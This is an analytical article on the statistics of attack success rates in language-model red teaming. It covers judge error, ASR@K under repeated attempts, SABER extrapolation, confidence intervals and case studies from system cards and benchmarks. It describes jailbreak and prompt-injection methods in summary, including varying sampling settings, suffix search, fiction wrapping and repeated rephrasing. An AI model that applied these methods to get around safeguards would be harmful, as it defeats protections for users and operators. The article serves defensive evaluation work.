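# Statistical reliability of attack success rates used to choose defenses for language models

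## What an attack success rate measures and how it guides defense

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that an attack gets a language model to fulfil. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with fraud or weapons, and people who want that help look for ways around the refusal. A jailbreak is an attack that gets around it, usually by rewording the request. Developers also attack their own systems to find the gaps before others do, which is called red teaming. For years red teaming mostly produced examples of bad behavior. Teams now increasingly use it to produce numbers, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes, and the usual number is the ASR.

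A security team with ten known weaknesses and money to fix two can simply choose the two with the highest ASRs. Whether that is wise depends on how the ASRs were measured.

### One test from start to finish

A test set contains *n* goals, such as a request for help building a phishing website. The attack turns each goal into a prompt, perhaps by adding text at the end or by encoding the words. A template surrounds the goal with wording that stays the same from one goal to the next, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) if the test uses one. The prompt goes to the target model, which is the model or the whole system under attack, and each response from the target model is one attempt.

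A judge then looks at the request and the response and gives a yes or a no. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases of refusal, a classifier or another language model. If *y*ᵢ is 1 when goal *i* counts as a success and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

With 100 goals and 30 successes, the ASR is 30%.

Despite its name, an attack success rate (ASR) is a share of goals rather than of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. The two are the same when each goal gets a single attempt. With more attempts, the tester has to decide how to combine the results into one success or failure per goal, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time. Each goal therefore has a per-goal success probability, *p*ᵢ, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. One-shot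 ASR gives every goal one attempt and estimates the average of the *p*ᵢ. ASR@K counts a goal as a success if any of the *K* attempts allowed to the attacker succeeds. The tester may make a different number of attempts per goal, *m*, and calculate ASR@K from those.

Judges sometimes miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 16 of those 20 along with 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) is 80%, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 10%. Its precision is 67%, because 16 of the 24 responses it flagged are harmful. The tester reports an ASR of 24%, but the correct figure is 20%.

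The true success rate, π, is the rate a perfect judge would find over the whole population of goals of interest to the tester. An ASR can differ from π because of sampling error, which comes from sampling only some goals and responses and shrinks with more data. It can also differ because of bias, an error in one direction that more data of the same kind does not remove.

### Scanners

Few teams run such tests by hand. A vulnerability scanner such as Garak, an open-source program, sends a stored set of adversarial prompts to a target model, applies a judge to the responses and reports the results by vulnerability category, a group of goals or attacks that testers report together and rank against other groups. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories with up to 100 prompts in each. By their count, 82% of Garak's built-in judges use fixed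 rules such as string matching. In 22 of the 25 categories, a language model acting as judge disagreed with Garak's own judges on more than 5% of responses.

Microsoft's counterpart is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool. In its release announcement, Microsoft (2024) described a test of one of its Copilot systems in which the red team picked a harm category, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the output in hours instead of weeks. PyRIT can also use each score to shape the next prompt, so a poor judge can misdirect the attack as well as miscount its results.

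Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* packages PyRIT as a service. It scans a model or application, scores each pair of attack and response, and returns a scorecard by attack technique and risk category. Microsoft supplies at most 100 goals for each of four content categories (violence, hate and unfairness, sexual content, and self-harm), so each rate on the scorecard is based on 100 goals or fewer unless the customer adds more. In one example, a Microsoft developer scanned several models and found Llama 3.1 8B harder to break than expected and Hermes 3 3B easy to break. The developer then split the ASR by category to see where attacks succeeded most.

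*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, assesses PyRIT for testing AI agents, including its use in the automated pipelines through which companies test and ship software. Its test plan counts ambiguous responses separately from refusals and successes. A plain attack success rate has no ambiguous category, so the judge must classify every doubtful response as a success or a failure.

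These sources document how teams produce the ASR and what vendors offer it for. Microsoft (2025) says the purpose is to find risks and ensure strong safeguards before a system goes into production. How customers use their scorecards is much less clear. Erez and colleagues write that ASR influences model comparisons and deployment decisions, which is plausible, but they cite earlier literature for this and don't describe a case.

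### System cards

A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Recent cards are more useful here than scanner documentation, because they show the same attack with a defense switched on and off. (A defense, or mitigation, is any measure that aims to lower attack success: further training, a filter, a limit on use.)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, has unusually detailed tables on prompt injection, although Anthropic announced the model's successor in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email. For coding tasks, the firm Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario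 against the newer models. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker and repeated the test. The defense consists of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The share of attempts is the average of the estimated *p*ᵢ, with *m* = 200. The scenario count is ASR@200. These are the results for models with extended thinking on:

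| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31/40) | 2.05% (18/40) | 56.87% (38/40) | 12.80% (36/40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31/40) | 2.42% (20/40) | 86.87% (40/40) | 34.09% (39/40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27/40) | 0.39% (11/40) | 90.93% (40/40) | 18.21% (40/40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 19.47% (36/40) | 15.76% (35/40) |

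The probes cut Fable 5.1's per-attempt attack success rate by more than three quarters against either attacker. However, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. The probes would therefore be useful to someone worried about a single malicious email, but someone who expects a patient attacker with 200 tries would keep looking for a better defense.

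The table also contains a rank reversal, a change in the order of two items when the data or a measurement choice changes. Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one, with or without probes. Much of this has little to do with Fable 5.1 itself, because requests that a classifier flags as possible cybersecurity misuse go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Under the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and no attacks succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The row labeled Fable 5.1 therefore measures the whole product and mostly reflects Opus 4.8.

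In one case, a breakdown of the ASR directed work on a defense. After tracing the successes to the fallback model, Anthropic wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact. The numbers also inform public claims. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, published on September 22, 2026, Anthropic told customers that the new model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

Anthropic said it gave Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and it did not cite an ASR ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also justifies the wider margin by that model's capabilities. Anthropic explains elsewhere that with a wider margin, the classifiers block more harmless requests in exchange for more confidence that they catch harmful ones. An ASR does not measure how many harmless requests are blocked. Some teams probably sort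 their vulnerability categories by ASR and spend money on the highest ones first, since a scorecard by category makes that the obvious approach, but this is still mostly a guess.

### What the number is an estimate of

Comparing results across developers is even harder. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's figures for the Opus 4.8 browser agent (31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them) with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, and found that OpenAI had published a robustness score against known attacks, on which higher is better. Reversing one of the scales would not make the results comparable, because they measure different things.

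Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing a hypothetical clinical trial with a hypothetical jailbreak test. In the trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or standard care, and after three years 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. In the jailbreak test, a team tries two jailbreaks on one model and gets ASRs of 65% and 40%. In both cases, the first observed rate is indisputably higher than the second.

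The researchers want to know the survival rate among all the patients who might receive the treatment, not just those in the trial. That unknown rate is the estimand, and the 65% is an estimate of it. Drawing a conclusion about the estimand from the estimate is an inference, which requires at least a test of whether chance could explain the gap. Calling the treatment "superior" is a further step, an evaluation, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right outcome to judge by, given side effects and cost. The claims "jailbreak T beats jailbreak C" and "category A is our worst vulnerability" involve the same two steps, though people usually don't say so.

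A larger sample cannot fix a comparison between two different quantities. If the researchers in the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, enrolling more patients would have made the estimated difference more precise, but it still would not have shown which treatment worked better. Medical journals would reject such a comparison, but red teaming studies often make an equivalent one, for instance by giving one attack hundreds of attempts per goal and the other only one.

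To define the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down what counts as success, which population of goals they care about, and under what conditions the attacker works. Changing any of these changes π. For example, on Gray Swan's public benchmark of prompt injections, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September card, the rates for the same models are 4.8% and 6.5%. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests began to include fallback models. Both pairs of figures can be correct because they estimate different quantities. In this case, the changes did not affect which model had the lower rate.

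### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give about the same number, and valid if it measures what the tester intends it to measure.

When success rates are low, a difference between them can easily be due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, the earlier attacker's success rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20% of attempts when the probes were switched on, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 4 to 7. Over 8,000 attempts, that is about 12 successes without the probes and 16 with them. The increase is more likely to be luck than a sign that the probes helped the attacker. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise.

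An ASR can stay steady across repeated runs and still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. They also reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from providers' usage policies. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Yet Chu and colleagues had highlighted that category as having the highest ASR on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, above 80%. A developer who ranked categories by this test would have started by defending against political questions, most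 of which broke no clear rule, and rerunning the test would have led to the same choice.

Cases like this lead Chouldechova and colleagues to treat validity as a larger problem than reliability. They argue from examples and from the algebra of judge error, so this ranking is more a judgment than a measurement. It may also understate the reliability problem for small categories, since one changed verdict among ten goals moves the rate by ten points. But they are right that more testing improves only reliability, because additional goals and attempts shrink sampling error but don't fix a goal that was harmless to begin with.

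An error in the level of an attack success rate may not matter to someone choosing defenses. A judge that misses a fifth of the successes in every category, and raises no false alarms, lowers every rate by a fifth but doesn't change their order. If it misses successes in only one category, that category can rank lower than it should and lose its place in the budget. Even then the error may be harmless, either because one filter covers both of the categories that switched places or because a single success is bad enough to require a fix however low its rate. A defender needs to know which errors can change the order of vulnerabilities, and which of those changes would alter the decision.

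## How many attempts count as one success

One-shot attack success rate (ASR) allows an attacker one attempt per goal, and ASR@*K* allows *K* attempts. Researchers call both the "attack success rate", although they can be very different for the same attack on the same model.

Take a goal on which each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and suppose that attempts don't affect each other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

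$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, though the attack has not become any better in the meantime. For a whole test set, ASR@K is the average over the goals:

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

### Why the spread across goals matters

In a hypothetical vulnerability category A, every goal has a per-attempt success probability *p* of 0.10. In category B, 15% of the goals succeed on every attempt and the rest never do. With one attempt, B looks worse, with an ASR of 15% compared with 10% for A. A second attempt raises A's ASR to 19% but leaves B's at 15%, because repeating an attempt in B never changes the outcome. After twenty attempts, A's ASR is about 88% and B's is still 15%. A team that ranks by one-attempt ASR would fix B first, while a team that expects persistent attackers would fix A first, even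 though both measured ASR correctly.

ASR@K is an average over goals, so putting the one-shot ASR into the formula as if it were *p* overestimates it when some goals are harder than others. For category B, this gives 96% after twenty attempts, when the right answer is 15%. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the easy goals gain little from extra attempts and cannot make up for the hard ones. For a given one-shot ASR, ASR@K is therefore highest when all goals are equally hard.

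Two defenses with the same one-shot ASR can also differ after repeated attempts. Suppose one defense halves *p* on every goal in category A, and another makes half of the goals impossible but doesn't change *p* on the rest. Both cut the one-shot ASR from 10% to 5%. After twenty attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 64% of the goals under the first defense and 44% under the second. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 99% and 50%.

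Published results for AI agents suggest that real attack goals vary a lot in difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every goal had a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If all goals were equally difficult, the second figure would be almost 100%. Some goals are therefore much harder to achieve than the average implies, and one-attempt ASR doesn't show how many.

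### The 392-to-1 comparison

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published a jailbreak called generation exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

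Chouldechova and colleagues counted the attempts each attack made. Generation exploitation drew 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge to rule on. GCG ran 500 steps of optimization but ended with a single response per goal. With 392 attempts, any goal with a *p* of at least 1% has a chance of 98% or more of succeeding at least once, so the 89% is very weak evidence of how good each attempt was. This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 responses, using strings from different steps of its search.

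They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every combination of settings. On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The best-of-49 rate, ASR@49, rose with temperature.

The spread of the *p*ᵢ explains this. At low temperature the model gives nearly the same response every time, so most *p*ᵢ are close to 0 or 1, as in category B. Raising the temperature lowers the chance of success on many goals but raises it slightly above zero on others. These changes roughly cancel in the average, while ASR@49 rises because a small *p*ᵢ is enough over 49 attempts. On the smaller 7B chat model, however, one-shot ASR rose more noticeably with temperature.

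Simply repeating a plain request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unaltered prompts from Chu and colleagues' comparison to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were not really harmful, so I would not put weight on the exact 83%. But an attack with *K* attempts should at least beat *K* plain requests before anyone attributes its success to the jailbreak technique.

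Readers often can't tell which quantity a paper reports. "Top-1" is a common label for ASR@K, but *GPTFuzzer* uses it for the ASR of the single best template. Ten templates that each succeed on a different tenth of the goals score 100% under the first meaning and 10% under the second. *The Great Pretender* (2026) does the opposite of ASR@K and counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds.

### Estimating ASR@K from recorded runs

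A tester who has recorded *m* attempts per goal can calculate ASR@K for any *K* up to *m* without running anything again. If *c*ᵢ of the *m* attempts on goal *i* succeeded, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{K}}{\binom{m}{K}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *K* recorded attempts that contain no success. With one success in four attempts and *K* = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so the goal contributes 0.5. Each set is a fair sample of *K* independent attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true ASR@K. The simpler method of substituting *c*/*m* for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* gives 0.44 here and is too low on average.

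Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, used this estimator on coding agents. Each of their 212 tasks contains a trap, such as a tool description that tells the agent to send off its stored credentials, and a program checks whether the harm actually happened. They ran 11 models in up to five harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools), with four runs per task. A task counted only if the agent had also completed a harmless version of it in all four runs. Three of the models show how the spread works:

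| Model | Harm in no run | Harm in 1–3 runs | Harm in all 4 runs | ASR@1 | ASR@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33% | 15% | 52% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26% | 30% | 44% | 59.0% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 12% | 45% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Opus 4.6 resembles category B. Nearly nine tenths of its tasks had the same result in every run, so three more attempts added only 5.5 points to its attack success rate. Qwen3.7-Max has twice GPT-5.5's share of tasks with mixed results, and it goes from slightly safer than GPT-5.5 at one run to clearly less safe at four. The one-run difference of 0.9 points is about as large as GPT-5.5's ordinary variation between runs, so the two models are better described as tied at one run and different at four than as having switched places. They also ran in somewhat different sets of harnesses.

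Across all the models, ASR rose from 46% with one run to 55% with four. With equal chances it would have reached 91%.

### Predicting more attempts than anyone ran

The estimator only works for *K* up to *m*, but attackers may make more than *m* attempts. Running a thousand attempts per goal is expensive, so testers would like to predict ASR@1000 from a hundred attempts.

The shortcut formula badly underestimates success here. If every goal in a set has a *p* of 0.001, a thousand attempts per goal would succeed at least once on 63% of the goals. But with only a hundred attempts per goal, about nine goals in ten show no success. The formula predicts no success on those goals for any number of attempts, so its overall prediction for a thousand attempts is near 10%.

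*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that improves on estimating every *p*ᵢ separately by estimating the shape of their distribution. It assumes that the *p*ᵢ follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many goals have a *p*ᵢ close to zero.

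The tester makes *m* attempts on each goal and counts the successes. Under the Beta assumption, the probability of seeing *c* successes on a goal is

$$P(c)=\binom{m}{c}\frac{B(c+\alpha,\;m-c+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the Beta function, a standard mathematical function. This is the Beta-binomial distribution. The fit consists of finding the α and β that make the observed counts for all the goals most probable. It takes into account that zero successes in a hundred attempts is compatible with a small positive *p*, which is exactly what the shortcut ignores.

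Averaging (1 − *p*)^*K* over the fitted distribution then gives the share of goals that survive *K* attempts. For large *K*, this leads to a simple scaling law:

$$\text{ASR@}K \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}K^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the ratio in front is a constant. The surviving share shrinks as a power of *K*, and α sets the speed. Ten times as many attempts leave 69% of the survivors standing if α is 0.16, but only 16% if α is 0.8. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round and links a small α to fast growth.)

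The anchored estimator, which did best in most of their tests, replaces the constant with something the tester has measured directly, namely ASR@m:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}K}=1-(1-\text{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 80% of goals after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.4. The share of goals without a success would then shrink from 20% to about 8% by the thousandth attempt, for a predicted ASR@1000 of about 92%.

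Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. When predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per goal, SABER's anchored estimator was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the shortcut formula by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the detailed results give 1.66.) A few of the twelve combinations had success rates so close to 100% that neither method could be off by much. SABER's advantage is still large in the harder cases. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the true figure was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the shortcut 77.2%.

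They also found a reversal much like the one between categories A and B. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model to write its additions beat one that scrambles letters and capitals at random when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts the scrambling was ahead, so a tester who stopped at one would have misidentified the bigger threat from anyone willing to make 15. The fitted distributions imply one-shot rates of about 27% for the trained attack and 15% for the scrambling, but α is 0.16 for the trained attack and 0.37 for the scrambling.

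### How far to trust the extrapolation

SABER relies on the Beta distribution being right in a range that nobody has observed. Most goals that first succeed between the hundredth and the thousandth attempt have a *p* below 1%, and a hundred attempts are barely enough to tell these goals apart. A goal with a *p* of 0.0005 has a 95% chance of showing no success in a hundred attempts, which makes it look the same as an impossible goal. But a thousand attempts would produce at least one success for 39% of such goals.

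Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption against their data. Nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. Predictions for the two that failed were still within about 2.3 points, while the prediction for the marginal one was 6 points too low, the largest error of all. Passing is only mildly reassuring, because the test compares the whole distribution with the data, while the prediction depends on the distribution's lower end.

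A Beta distribution also cannot represent impossible goals, such as those that a filter blocks every time, so under the scaling law ASR@K always reaches 100% eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of goals has a *p* of exactly zero, so that the curve levels off below 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports fitting such a version to a different attack, where many goals were never achieved in 100 attempts. The fit was still poor, because some goals were achieved almost every time and a long tail of others only rarely. The fitting procedure was simpler than SABER's, which may partly explain the poor fit. I suspect the problem is common, though, because many tasks in V3AST-Bench had the same result in all four runs.

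The other assumption is that attempts are independent, and the experiments hardly test it. For each goal, Feng and colleagues collected 10,000 independent attempts, used them to calculate the true ASR@1000, and drew the 100 "observed" attempts from the same pool, so independence was built in. A real attacker may learn from each refusal, which raises *p* as the attempts go on, while a provider that suspends suspicious accounts pushes *p* toward zero. SABER's attempts each use a newly generated prompt, but even an attacker who learns nothing can break the assumption by reusing one prompt, because a bad prompt doesn't improve when it is sent again.

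SABER's predicted ASR was also too low in nine of the twelve combinations. Because such errors understate the risk to a defender, I would not use it to declare a category safe. I would use it to decide whether a test with a thousand attempts is worth running, and to plan usage limits by solving the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. In one case, SABER predicted from the first 200 attempts per goal that an attacker would need 466 to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484.

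### Matching the budgets

One possible remedy for an unequal comparison is to give both attacks the same number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried this with two attacks on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, using 50 harmful requests. One attack, DeepInception, wraps the request in layers of fiction. The other, rewriting, rephrases the request repeatedly. DeepInception originally got one response per request, while rewriting could get up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each.

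| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (1 response) | 64% (5 searches, up to 5 rounds each) |
| Revised budgets | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (1 search, up to 5 rounds) |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. DeepInception's gain is easy to interpret, because only the number of responses changed. Rewriting's loss of 48 points is harder to interpret, because cutting five searches to one reduced the number of responses and also left one starting point instead of five. Each rephrasing builds on the one before, so a search that starts badly may stay bad, and five rounds of one search explore less than the opening rounds of five searches would. Separating the two effects would take at least one more test, such as five searches of one round each, which also allows five responses. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run such a test, and they don't attribute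 the whole swing to the number of responses. They also ran each version only once, so some of the swing may be due to chance.

Attacks that draw equal numbers of responses don't necessarily take equal effort either. Rewriting also calls the model to rephrase the request and check for refusals, and GCG does most of its computation before it draws the one response that counts. A tester therefore has to decide which resource limits the attacker. For an attacker using a provider's public service, it is probably the number of requests, because the provider can see and restrict them.

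In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of their three judges had found any successes. With 100, a keyword rule that looks for phrases of refusal counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model applying stricter criteria counted 50%. One author informally read the responses and counted about 42%. Part of the increase is spurious, since some responses were incoherent and one false alarm among 100 responses is enough to count a request as a success. But the manual figure suggests that much of the increase is real.

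### Repeated attempts against agents

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) directly tested the effect of repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025. Its staff used prompt injections to attack an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25, and the rates for individual tasks also changed significantly.

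That model is long out of date, but the pattern matches the newer results. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would have produced at least one success in essentially all of them, but in about a fifth, every attempt failed. CAISI concludes that measuring success over multiple attempts may give a more realistic estimate of risk when an attacker can repeat an attack cheaply.

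Developers have been slow to report results at several attempt counts. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, and Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. A customer can't work out ASR@100 from a single score without knowing how much the goals differ, just as nobody could have predicted category A's 88% from its 10% without knowing that its goals were all alike.

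When attackers make a very large number of attempts, recording only whether each model was ever hijacked can hide differences between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so this measure would rank all 13 equal, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models.

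## Random variation and sample size

If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 goals, its ASR is 50%, but another 50 goals of the same kind might have given 44% or 58%. The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate $\hat\pi$ measured on *n* goals with one attempt each, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n}}$$

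If an attack succeeds on 25 of 50 goals, the standard error of its success rate is 7.1 percentage points. About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 64%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many goals.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged developers to report the standard error and the number of questions with every test score, and much of the later work builds on or disputes it. The practice has spread slowly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

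### Rates near 0% and 100%

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This approximation fails when the rate is close to 0%, as with a good defense, or close to 100%, as with a strong attack.

With no successes in 50 goals, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that the attack never works. With one success, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. The formula is unreliable near zero for two reasons. It uses the measured rate in place of the unknown true rate, and near zero a small error in the rate changes the standard error a lot. The possible results are also lopsided, because a count can't go below zero. If the true rate is 2%, a test with 50 goals will show no successes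 36% of the time, and the interval will then miss the true rate. Overall, this "95%" interval will contain the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of π instead of from the measured rate. It contains every π for which the measured rate lies within *z* standard errors, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for π gives

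$$\frac{\hat\pi+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its upper limit is the π at which the chance of getting the observed number of successes or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the π at which the chance of getting that number or more is 2.5%. With no successes, the upper limit solves (1 − π)^*n* = 0.025, so it is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

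| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% | 35.5% to 64.5% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |

A category with no successful attacks in 50 goals could still have a true success rate of 7%, and with only ten goals the true rate could be near 30%.

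Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated data with known true rates, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, less often. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval both performed well. Clopper-Pearson intervals tended to be wider than necessary. Wilson is therefore the better default, but a developer who wants to tell customers that an attack almost never works may prefer the wider Clopper-Pearson interval.

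Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times and measures the spread of the results, also failed in these simulations. If 0 out of 50 attacks succeed, every resample also contains 0 successes, so bootstrapping shows no spread. Arawjo likewise warns against it for tests with fewer than 100 items, and has written software that does not report any statistics for fewer than 15.

### More goals or more attempts

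A tester who makes *m* attempts on each goal and averages all the results gets an estimate of one-shot ASR with the variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n}+\frac{E[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nm}$$

Var(*p*ᵢ)/*n* is the variation from the choice of goals, some of which are easier than others. The other term is the variation from the responses, which vary by chance even for the same goal. With one attempt per goal, the two terms add up to π(1 − π)/*n*, the square of the ordinary standard error. More attempts per goal reduce only the variation from the responses.

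Two hypothetical categories from the discussion of repeated attempts are the extreme cases. In category A, every goal has a success probability of 0.10, so all the variation comes from the responses. With 50 goals, the standard error is 4.2 points for one attempt per goal and just under 1 point for twenty, the same as for 1,000 goals with one attempt each. In category B, 15% of goals always succeed and the rest never do. With 50 goals, the standard error is 5 points however many attempts each goal gets, and only more goals can reduce it.

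Miller works out a case in between, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second attempt on each goal cuts the variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Most real tests look more like category B. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's results in V3AST-Bench imply that differences between tasks make up roughly 85% of the one-run variance, so even unlimited reruns of the same tasks would shrink the standard error by less than a tenth.

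Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern in harmful requests without a jailbreak. Larsen sent 876 of them to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). A judge classified each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 combinations.

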